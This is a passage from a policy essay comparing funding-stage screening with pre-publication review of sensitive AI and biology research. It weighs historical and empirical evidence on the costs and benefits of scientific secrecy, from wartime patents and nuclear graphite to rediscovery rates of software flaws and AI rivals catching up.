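The policy places few restrictions on AI. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even if that research designs new microbes, unless it involves a foreign entity on a list of concern. The rules apply once someone proposes to make the design in a laboratory. The White House will convene a group of officials to monitor biology that uses AI, rather than bar funding for it, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The 2024 policy went slightly further by encouraging universities to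 assess such AI models themselves.

### One proposal under the 2026 policy

Suppose a university group wants to train a model to predict which mutations would let a flu virus escape existing vaccines, then make some of the predicted variants to test the model.

Before applying, the lead scientist must decide whether the project could count as dangerous gain-of-function research, and confirm her decision in writing. The variants might resist immunity, so she reports that the project could count. She writes a first analysis of its risks and benefits with a university committee of at least five members, none of whom has a stake in the project. A designated university official certifies that the application is accurate.

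If the agency is interested, the scientist and the committee prepare a full assessment and a plan for keeping the work within permitted limits. The agency sends both to a new government-wide review body, which should make a recommendation within 90 days. In an emergency, the deadline can be shortened to 30 days or less. The agency then decides whether to fund the project.

The policy describes this body as "independent third-party", but the funding agencies set it up. It is more independent than the old arrangement, in which each department reviewed its own projects. But Reason points out that oversight fully outside the funding departments would need an act of Congress.

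The grant can come with conditions such as changes to the experiment, better computer security or limits on who can enter the laboratory. The plan can also require the group to alert journal publishers before submitting a manuscript. If a journal asks, the authors must state in their cover letter what precautions they took and whether the committee reviewed the work. The policy suggests editors consider stricter review for such papers.

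None of this gives an official the power to approve the paper. The health department's summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, says the policy is not intended to impede publishing. However, the permitted safeguards include "other information sharing management", which is broad enough to cover showing the agency a manuscript first. The 2024 policy was more explicit about controlling communication. Its plans had to cover the communication of research as well as its conduct, and researchers had to follow them whenever they shared results. It even anticipated that a university committee might find no workable safeguard except not communicating the research. The U.S. Government also published accompanying guidance, with an appendix on communicating findings responsibly.

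Once the work starts, the committee checks it at least once a year. If a result might fall into the banned category, the scientist has to stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours. If she fails to recognise and report it, she can lose the grant and up to five years of federal life-science funding. The agency must also state in the grant that compliance is material to payment. That phrase comes from the False Claims Act, under which a university that lies to get paid can owe three times the government's loss. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the applications in which scientists reported no risk.

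Researchers have few ways to object. The 2024 policy required universities to let them appeal the committee's findings, but the 2026 policy sets out no appeal process.

If the same group only trained the model and did no laboratory work, it would normally avoid this process, but it could still publish much the same list of mutations, without the experimental confirmation. The policy counts an "information hazard" as a relevant harm, but the government has chosen to monitor computational work, which includes nearly all AI research, before regulating it.

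### Screening for foreign access

Congress required the National Science Foundation (NSF) to consider national security in its grants. NSF's *Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST)* (2024) describes how the agency does this. Staff first check whether the researchers hold worrying foreign positions or funding, and whether they have disclosed everything they should. A team of five or six NSF staff then looks at the project's foreseeable national security implications, with security experts from elsewhere in the government observing when needed. If the team is worried, NSF and the university discuss how to reduce the risk. NSF promises in the memo to look for ways to "get to 'yes'", and the memo doesn't mention reviewing papers.

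NSF began in fiscal 2025 with only quantum research proposals that had already passed scientific review. AIP reported that Rebecca Keiser, then NSF's head of research security, said AI might follow if the pilot worked. She was "very nervous" about applying the method to everything, since NSF receives more than 43,000 proposals a year and funds more than 11,000. If five people each spent half a day on every funded proposal, the reviews would take 27,500 working days, or about 125 people working full time. Stony Brook University's *National Science Foundation (NSF) Research Security Guidance* now tells its researchers that NSF may examine work in critical and emerging technologies generally.

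Congress had also asked NSF for a list of sensitive research areas. Following advice from JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government, NSF replied that a list could be counterproductive. According to NSF, JASON had also found that openness in fundamental research "promote[s] scientific discovery, which improves national security".

NSF has since moved towards a simpler rule about partners. Its July 2026 letter, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, announced that senior researchers may not use NSF money to work with organisations on US restricted-party lists, or hold a post with one during the grant. Applicants will have to certify this from fiscal 2027. NSF had concluded that no safeguards were enough for such partners. The rule is easy to apply, but a dangerous project by an all-American team would pass it.

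Canada did publish lists of technologies and institutions. Since May 2024, its federal research councils have refused a grant if the project would advance a listed technology and any of the researchers has ties to a listed foreign institution. The technologies include machine learning and natural language processing, which make up a large part of AI research, but the rule doesn't cover studies that only use existing AI, for example to read medical scans. The first list of institutions named about 100 in China, Iran and Russia, many with military links. Researchers with named roles on an application sign a form confirming that they have no such ties. Like NSF's new rule, the Canadian one concerns who does the research, and it doesn't restrict what a team with no listed ties can publish.

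The European Union comes closer to publication review. Applicants to Horizon Europe, its research programme for 2021 to 2027, complete a security self-assessment and an ethics self-assessment, which has a section on AI and questions about possible misuse. If a proposal raises security issues, the European Commission and national experts examine it and can add requirements to the grant agreement. These can include classifying some of the results or marking a report as sensitive so that only named recipients get it. A group therefore knows before it signs which parts of its work it can't publish freely.

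Britain divides the screening of sensitive research among several bodies. The main funders of biomedical research have asked applicants about the risk of misuse since 2005. The Foreign Office separately vets many foreign researchers before they can work on sensitive subjects. Ministers can also intervene when a university passes sensitive technology to a partner, and AI is one of 17 sectors that get special attention. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing a computer-vision technology to a Chinese company, though the decision did not restrict the publication of any paper.

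### Stanford's review of AI grants

Stanford University has tried screening AI research for misuse as part of a broader review of social risks. In 2020 its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, which funds research across the university, began withholding money until applicants completed an Ethics and Society Review. *Ethics and society review* (2021), by Stanford computer scientist Michael Bernstein and colleagues, describes the first year.

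Applicants write a short statement about how their project might harm society and what they will do about it. After the ordinary scientific review, professors from fields such as medicine, philosophy and political science read the statements. They can approve a statement, or discuss it with the researchers until the plan improves. University ethics boards usually can't review projects this way, because under American rules they are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying a study's results.

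The panel read 41 proposals in the first year, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It followed up with the researchers on all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, people the researchers had failed to consult, dual use, and unrepresentative data. In a later survey, 58% of researchers said the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

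The survey covered only 26 people, who may have wanted to please an institute that funds them, and nobody measured whether the changes prevented any harm. The results are still some evidence that a review of AI proposals needn't be slow or unpopular, at least when almost everyone is funded. But the panel had no access to intelligence and wasn't trying to keep secrets, so its success is little evidence of how researchers would react to a screen that sometimes refused them.

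### The two approaches side by side

The table describes typical American arrangements.

| | Screening at the funding stage | Review before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Before the award, with checks during the project | After a result exists |
| Who is covered | Applicants, and sometimes their whole institution | Whoever a law, contract or request reaches, possibly including companies |
| Legal basis | Terms that researchers accept with the money | Contract or request in most cases; a general law would face a free-speech challenge |
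| Information available to the reviewer | A plan, the team's record and a guess at the results | The result, and usually a manuscript |
| Cost of wrongly saying no | Useful research never happens | A known result stays private, perhaps until someone else finds it |
| Cost of wrongly saying yes | Public money produces a dangerous result, which officials may still catch | The result is public for good |
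| Sanction | Loss of the grant, up to five years without funding, liability for false statements | From none, for a request, to prison |
| Appeal | Often only to the university or the agency | The agency and sometimes the courts; nothing formal for a request |

### What an early decision gains and loses

Screening at the funding stage can make a project safer in ways that later review can't. In the bird flu case, a funder could have asked both teams to use a milder virus, as Kawaoka's did. By the time the US biosecurity board saw the manuscripts, it could only recommend publishing them in full or with parts left out. Similarly, the funder of a model that breaks into computers could require the group to train it on a closed network or test it on software that nobody uses any more.

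Screening at the funding stage is also easier to defend in law, because courts give a government more freedom to choose what it funds than to stop people from publishing. President Reagan's 1985 directive likewise requires agencies to decide, before they award funding, whether research should be secret.

The drawback of screening at the funding stage is that the panel has to predict what the research will lead to. The engineers who built the transformer would have applied for a grant to improve machine translation, and a careful panel would have readily approved it. A panel cautious enough to reject projects like that one would also have rejected a great deal of harmless work. Cheap ideas may not need a grant at all, because a graduate student can try one on a machine the laboratory already owns.

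Mistakes by a funder are also harder to see. When officials suppress a finished paper, its authors know what they found and can complain about the suppression, but nobody knows what the suspended tuberculosis projects would have found. The project leaders can't easily go to court either. In an interim order of August 2025 about cancelled NIH grants, the Supreme Court indicated that such disputes mostly belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but can't usually make an agency resume funding.

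A funding agency with this much discretion can use it for purposes other than security. In November 2026, the American Institute of Biological Sciences joined 70 other organisations in asking Congress to block a proposed White House rule on federal grants, because they think it would allow political interference at NIH (AIBS, 2026). Their complaint isn't about misuse screening, but a later administration could use any new power to stop grants on security grounds against research it merely dislikes. Refusing a grant also requires much less explanation than a court order does.

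For AI, though, the most serious gap in funding-stage screening is that it misses privately funded work. Google employed most of the transformer's inventors, and no agency funded the code-breaking research that the NSA reportedly asked three companies to pause. Biology has a milder version of the problem, because federal grants support a large share of its basic research but very little frontier AI research. The U.S. Government concedes in a footnote that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research, including privately funded work, will take new legislation. The rules for screening DNA orders, which suppliers check for dangerous sequences, have the same gap. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that the government has a workable system for federally funded science and that Congress must close the gap for everybody else.

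### Combining the two

A grant could leave researchers free to publish unless a result crosses a line that they and the funding agency agreed on at the start. American biology rules already work partly this way, requiring researchers to stop and report when an experiment turns out more dangerous than expected. For a project on software flaws, the line might be a model that breaks into a fully updated, widely used program without human help. If that happened, the researchers would tell the agency and the program's maker, and hold the paper for up to 30 days. If the agency didn't object in writing by then, the researchers could publish.

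An invented example shows why attaching the publication clause to risky projects might be better than refusing to fund them. Suppose an agency is about to fund 1,000 projects, ten of which will produce a sensitive result. Its screen flags six of the ten, but also 10% of the other 990, or 99 harmless projects. If the agency refuses every flagged project, it loses those 99 to stop six. If it attaches the clause instead, the 99 go ahead and never trigger it. The agency could also cover the four sensitive projects the screen missed by putting the clause in all 1,000 grants, which would add little burden because few results would trigger it.

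Oversight then depends on researchers noticing and admitting that they have crossed the line. A group close to the line might avoid running the test that would show which side it is on. Random audits, like those the biology policy allows, would help, as would basing the line on something the group would measure anyway. This works for software flaws and code-breaking, but badly for training methods, where the line is hard to draw.

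The clause for AI should probably differ from the biological one by usually letting the group continue its research while keeping the result private. Biologists have to stop work because the altered microbe could escape, whereas an AI result on a secure computer mostly becomes dangerous when it leaves that computer.

Lawyers would need to word the clause carefully so that the group keeps the fundamental-research exclusion from US export rules. A clause that restricts nothing until a result crosses the threshold should be less of a problem than a general right to review manuscripts, but a cautious university would want confirmation from the Commerce Department before signing.

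A lighter way to combine the two would be to pass information from the funder to the publisher. The 2026 biology policy expects authors to tell a journal, if it asks, that their project went through a risk review. AI conferences could ask the same question on their submission forms, so that editors would know which few papers needed a specialist. The answer would come too late if the authors had already posted a preprint, so the grant would have to require them to send the paper to a named contact before posting it.

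Governments could also extend these terms beyond grants. The new biology terms also apply to contracts, and a university or company that takes any federal life-science money must report its privately funded gain-of-function work to its main funding agency each year. Most leading AI companies want government contracts, and many academics use computing time arranged by the government, so officials could make a similar reporting duty a condition of the contracts or the computing time. Reporting that a sensitive result exists is a much smaller demand than submitting every paper, and it should be easier to defend in court. But a company can avoid a contract term by giving up the contract, and government work probably brings in only a small part of the largest AI companies' revenue.

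## Does withholding results reduce misuse, and what does it cost?

Withholding a result can reduce misuse for a while, mainly when defenders can fix the problem before anyone else discovers the same result. Nobody seems to have measured this directly for AI research. The closest evidence comes from wartime patents, software flaws and an episode in the history of the atomic bomb. It suggests that secrecy can stop a method from spreading, and that most of the harm comes from keeping the method secret for years.

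People who ask researchers to withhold a result assume that secrecy helps defenders more than it hurts them. Secrecy gives defenders time while attackers lack the method, but most defenders lack it too, so fewer people can work on a fix.

### When publication helps attackers

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe analysed this trade-off in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019). A paper helps an attacker only if he can use the knowledge and would not have had it otherwise. A leading spy agency might have found the method anyway, and most amateurs couldn't follow it. A paper therefore does most harm through people who can use a method they could not have invented.

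Shevlane and Dafoe ask the same two questions about defenders and add three more: how many extra people would look for a solution after reading the paper, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it would be to put in place everywhere.

Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers may already know about the flaw, the software's maker can usually fix it, and automatic updates can deliver the fix to millions of machines. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers have borrowed their ideas about disclosure from computer security, and that the same conclusion may not hold for AI. For example, a paper on imitating voices might help fraudsters immediately. Banks could stop accepting a voice as proof of identity over the phone, but there is no similarly quick way to make the public able to recognise fake voices.

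The answers also vary a lot within AI. Browser makers can often fix a flaw within weeks, while replacing encryption takes years, and a better training method gives defenders nothing specific to fix.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that people should judge the risk of a downloadable model by how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools. The same test suits papers, and it weakens the case for withholding a method that is already in textbooks.

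Wasil and colleagues are more worried about competition between AI developers. They point out that even if 90% of the groups trying to build very powerful AI are careful, the other 10% may be the most likely to release something dangerous. Publishing a method helps those groups too, while withholding it could give careful leaders more time for safety research. Wasil and colleagues admit that this works only if the leaders are more responsible than their rivals.

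Mark and Scher offer nuclear secrecy as a precedent. They note that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and that there are no widely publicised reports of a terrorist group or other private organisation possessing one. This is weak evidence that secrecy works, because a bomb also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to obtain. Mark and Scher also say that the basic science was already public and that building the weapons required infrastructure.

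### The graphite measurements of 1940

The best-known story of a useful scientific secret is about graphite, a form of carbon. To start a nuclear chain reaction in uranium, physicists needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many. The main candidates were graphite and heavy water, which was scarce.

In 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard asked other physicists to keep their results on uranium private. According to the historian Spencer Weart, he had by then been concentrating on nuclear energy and secrecy for over five years. The voluntary silence failed because Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris did not join it. The group published its results, and within days two German scientists had written to their government about the possibility of a nuclear explosive.

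Szilard had more success in 1940. He submitted *Divergent Chain Reaction in Systems Composed of Uranium and Carbon* (1940) to the *Physical Review* in February and then had the journal hold it back. That spring he worked with Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson at Columbia University to measure more accurately how many neutrons carbon absorbs, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official history. The result was encouraging for graphite, but the group did not publish it, even though Fermi disliked secrecy.

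In Germany, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested graphite themselves and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. *Scientists with a secret*, in Physics Today, dates their report to 20 January 1941. The German programme relied on heavy water instead and never had enough. The usual account is that Bothe had made an error, and that knowing the American figure might have changed the German programme considerably. Mark and Scher quote this account from Arvin Quist's history of classification.

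*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) challenges this account. Boron absorbs neutrons so strongly that even a trace can spoil graphite as a moderator. Bothe's graphite, made by Siemens, contained more boron than any that Fermi's group considered, and it really was impractical as a moderator. The Americans succeeded mainly because they could get exceptionally pure petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite, rather than because of a scientific breakthrough. In June 1940, American planners had already listed the purity and quantity of materials among the three questions that would decide the course of the work.

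If that is right, withholding the result denied Germany a hint that purer graphite would work, but not the means of making it. The hint could still have mattered, since officials might have paid for better graphite if they had known someone else had made it work. But German scientists had their own evidence about impurities. In April 1941 the physicist Wilhelm Hanle reported on how to detect boron in carbon. The case doesn't support the stronger claim that one unpublished number kept Germany from building a reactor.

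Withholding results can also reveal information. In June 1940, two Soviet physicists reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium sometimes splits without an outside trigger. No American replied in print, which helped persuade Soviet scientists that the United States had a large secret project. An AI company that suddenly stops publishing on one subject could give its rivals a similar clue.

### What secrecy did to wartime inventors

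*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) provides better evidence on the downsides of secrecy. During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered about 11,200 patent applications kept secret, or roughly one in 25. They covered radar, cryptography, synthetic rubber and much else. In late November 1945, officials lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once.

The mass release let Gross compare applications kept secret for long and short periods. An application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, and one from early 1945 for only a few months. He identified 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives and counted how often later patents cited those that were granted. To allow for differences between fields, he compared each secret patent with others of the same type and year.

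Among inventors without wartime research contracts, longer secrecy was associated with less follow-on work. Secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later, after adjustments, than those filed in 1940, which stayed secret for longer, and they received about 1.65 times as many citations. The difference came mainly from inventions filed three or four years after the original, and later inventors cited both groups about equally. Gross concludes that the country lost a generation of follow-on inventions because of secrecy, but that people did not forget the originals.

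He found no such loss among government contractors, who could get permission to share secret inventions with one another. That makes it more likely that the loss came from poor access to the inventions rather than from some other feature of secret patents.

Firms that received many secrecy orders were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, an effect that lasted until at least 1960. The effect was strongest among small firms and those without government contracts. Some may have kept inventing and held the results as trade secrets, but Gross thinks they probably did less research, since he would expect large firms to switch to trade secrets more quickly than small ones.

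Gross also checked whether the secrecy had worked. He took 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the titles of patents filed from 1940 to 1945, and traced them through later patents and Google's scanned books. Until 1945, stems from secret patents were no more common than the others, but their use jumped after officials lifted the secrecy orders.

This is good evidence that the inventions stayed out of public view, but we can't tell from books what foreign spies knew. The government also classified much other wartime research, so the patent orders may explain only part of the effect. A secrecy order withheld the patent as well as the description, so some firms may have left a field because they had lost their monopoly on an invention. An academic whose AI paper came out late would not face that loss.

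### How often do others find the same flaw?

Secrecy achieves less when other people soon make the same discovery. Two 2017 studies estimated how often this happens with software flaws. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND, studied exploits (working methods of using a flaw) that a private research group had collected. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, studied flaws reported to software makers.

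| | RAND | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 207 exploits, 2002–2016 | 2,679 mostly high-severity flaws in four products, 2009–2017 |
| What counted as rediscovery | Somebody outside the group made the flaw public | A second party reported the flaw, usually before a public repair |
| Early rediscovery | 0.87% in 90 days | 6.9% in a month for Chrome, 13.9% for Android |
| Longer-term figure | 5.7% in a year, 40% over 14 years | 12.7% overall |

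Herr and colleagues first estimated the rediscovery rate at 15% to 20%, about three times RAND's estimate, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. They lowered their estimate later that year because some apparent rediscoveries in Chrome were duplicate reports from the same person or from Google's own testing software.

The remaining gap comes largely from differences in the data each study had. RAND measured the overlap between one group's private collection and public knowledge. Herr and colleagues measured the overlap among many people searching the same popular products, often with similar tools. The flaws in RAND's data also came with working exploits, whereas some in the other study may be impossible to exploit, and exploitable flaws may be harder to find.

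Both figures have limitations. Herr and colleagues mostly can't detect rediscoveries of a flaw after a repair is public, because people then have little reason to report it again. This may partly explain why more than 60% of the rediscoveries they saw in Chrome and Android came within a month. RAND's 5.7% is a median for the group's whole collection, including old flaws that had already survived for years. Ablon also reports that a quarter of the flaws became public within about 18 months, so the risk for a newly discovered flaw may be higher than 5.7% a year.

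Governments most want to know how often a hostile agency secretly finds the same flaw, and neither study could measure that. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, points out that RAND's figure could overstate this rate, because foreign agencies may search different software. But the figure also leaves out theft, and leaks had recently exposed hacking tools belonging to the NSA and the CIA.

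AI has probably made rediscovery more common since 2017. Herr and colleagues counted two people who found the same vulnerability with the same testing program as separate discoverers, since an attacker could run the program too. A commercial AI model is a similar shared tool with many more users.

### How fast do AI rivals catch up?

A company can keep an AI method secret and still lose its lead within months. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but withheld the training method. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published its own method 130 days later along with R1, a model that performed about as well in mathematics and programming. The case isn't a clean test of independent discovery, because OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked and later said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on its models' answers.

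The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The gap reflects computing power as well as methods, and rivals might learn a particular method much sooner. Still, seven months is more than twice the 90-day Chinese lag mentioned by one of Reuters' sources. If rediscovering the weaknesses in current encryption took seven months on average, the weaknesses would have nearly a 40% chance of staying unknown until Anthropic and OpenAI finish their upgrades in mid-2027, compared with about 10% if it took 90 days.

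Two leading companies can be much closer than that. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026. The statement, open since the late 1970s, implies that some formulas with a short definition can't be computed with a manageable number of additions and multiplications. If Anthropic had kept its proof secret, OpenAI's would apparently have come out almost at once anyway.

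The coincidence doesn't establish a rate of rediscovery. Companies choose when to release a proof, so the discoveries may have been weeks apart, and news of one may have sped up the other. The pair also attracted attention because the releases coincided. To estimate a rate, someone would have to list everything each company had found, including unpublished results, and count the results on both lists.

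VP ≠ VNP was also a famous problem, so both companies knew exactly what to look for. But a rival may never think to ask the question behind a secret discovery. Results from two rich American companies with similar models are weak evidence of what a criminal group, or a Chinese laboratory with fewer chips, could do.

Code-breaking is a more relevant case, but less about it is public. Castro notes that Anthropic and OpenAI independently found weaknesses in current encryption, but outsiders can't tell whether they found the same ones. If they did, each company had at least one rival that made the same discovery before the public knew of it.

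### Errors that outsiders could have caught

Fewer people can read secret research and correct its errors. According to *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II*, both American and German physicists used a wrong figure for how carbon scatters neutrons, which undermined all their wartime measurements. Open publication might have exposed the error sooner, though the Americans built a working graphite reactor in 1942 despite it.

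The study of software flaws is a more recent example. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) recall having their paper reviewed by specialists over the winter and circulating it for further revision in March. Two mistakes came to light only after they published it in July. A small panel reviewing a paper in secret could easily miss such mistakes.

When a mathematical proof is withheld, computers can partly replace the readers who would have checked it. Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP came with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step, so a few people could have been confident in either proof without publishing it. But most AI papers report experiments, and no program can confirm that an experiment made a fair comparison or that its result will hold elsewhere.

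### Defenders and foreign researchers left out

Withholding results may lead people to repair the wrong thing because they don't know what is broken. Soghoian reports that in December 2026 the encryption engineer Filippo Valsorda had to infer from the NSA's guidance which systems the unpublished findings might affect. His best guess was one widely used form of elliptic-curve cryptography.

Supporters of secrecy can reply that defenders often need to know only what to replace, and that authors can share the details with the few people who need them. For example, Wasil and colleagues describe how the researchers who withheld the botulinum toxin's genetic sequence gave it to colleagues who could work on an antitoxin. This works when authors can identify the defenders, but it works less well for encryption, which thousands of organisations have built into their own products.

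A restricted circle of readers will often exclude foreigners, even when they are the best people to help. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger studied an extreme case in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018). The First World War and the boycott of German and Austrian scientists that followed cut many researchers off from the other side's work. Those who had relied most on leading foreign research then published less in the top scientific journals and produced less work that earned Nobel nominations.

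A review that delayed a few papers a year would do far less damage than a boycott covering all of science. The harm would be greater if companies barred foreign staff from whole subjects as a precaution. Gross' results for wartime contractors suggest that letting approved outsiders share the work would partly remedy this, but approval would have to extend to foreigners as well as Americans.

### Work moving abroad

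Critics also fear that controls will drive research to countries without them, though there is little direct evidence for this. In 2012 the US patent office asked whether it should extend secrecy orders to protect the economy as well as national security. Gross reports that companies and lobbying groups warned that this would discourage research or push it out of the American patent system. They had an interest in saying so, and the proposal would have covered far more inventions than a security rule.

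American controls on encryption exports in the 1990s didn't prevent foreign competition. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries. The count doesn't show that any company moved because of the controls, but American firms complained for years about losing customers to foreign competitors.

Large AI companies would find it hard to leave the United States, because most of their data centres, customers and investors are there. Individual researchers can move more easily, especially cryptographers, who need little more than a computer. A fixed one-month delay in publication would give them much less reason to leave than a ban on publishing about their subject.

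### Who gains power

An agency that reads results before anyone else gains influence over the people who produce them. The NSA could also use results that are not yet public to read other people's messages.

The largest companies may benefit too. In Gross' study, secrecy orders did less harm to large firms, and he notes that established firms can profit when secrecy keeps information from newer rivals. An AI company with thousands of researchers can keep building on a secret method internally, while a university group may spend months rediscovering it.

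Wasil and colleagues would accept some concentration of power among responsible companies if it slowed a dangerous race. A government could limit the agency's advantage by letting outside specialists see the same findings and by publishing how many papers it had delayed. It could do less to limit the companies' advantage, because they may keep their methods secret for commercial reasons even without a review.

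### The case for a short head start

Most of these drawbacks grow with time, so the case for withholding is strongest for delays of weeks. About 14% of the serious Android flaws in Herr and colleagues' data had a second reporter within a month. For the other 86%, as far as the reports show, keeping the flaw secret for a month could have given Google a head start on a repair. Herr and colleagues recommend faster repairs for the kinds of flaw that others tend to find quickly.

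Gross' results also favour short delays. He found that inventions kept secret for a long time from 1940 received fewer later citations, while those kept secret for only a few months in 1945 did not. Delaying an AI paper by 30 or 60 days would probably have little effect on later research, though it could hurt a student looking for a job.

Unlike a software flaw, a new training method has no repair to wait for, so the head start gained by withholding it has no natural end. Withholding it might still give a careful company more time for safety work, as Wasil and colleagues hope, but the company could also use that time to make its models more capable. The evidence on patents and software flaws doesn't show which it would do.

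Officials may also extend a short delay. In the Second World War, a recommendation from any one of four agencies was enough to make an invention secret, but all four had to agree to release it, which took two to six months. An official wrote in 1945 that reviewers naturally tended to "play it safe" and leave secrecy orders in place. This is another reason to let authors publish by default at the deadline.
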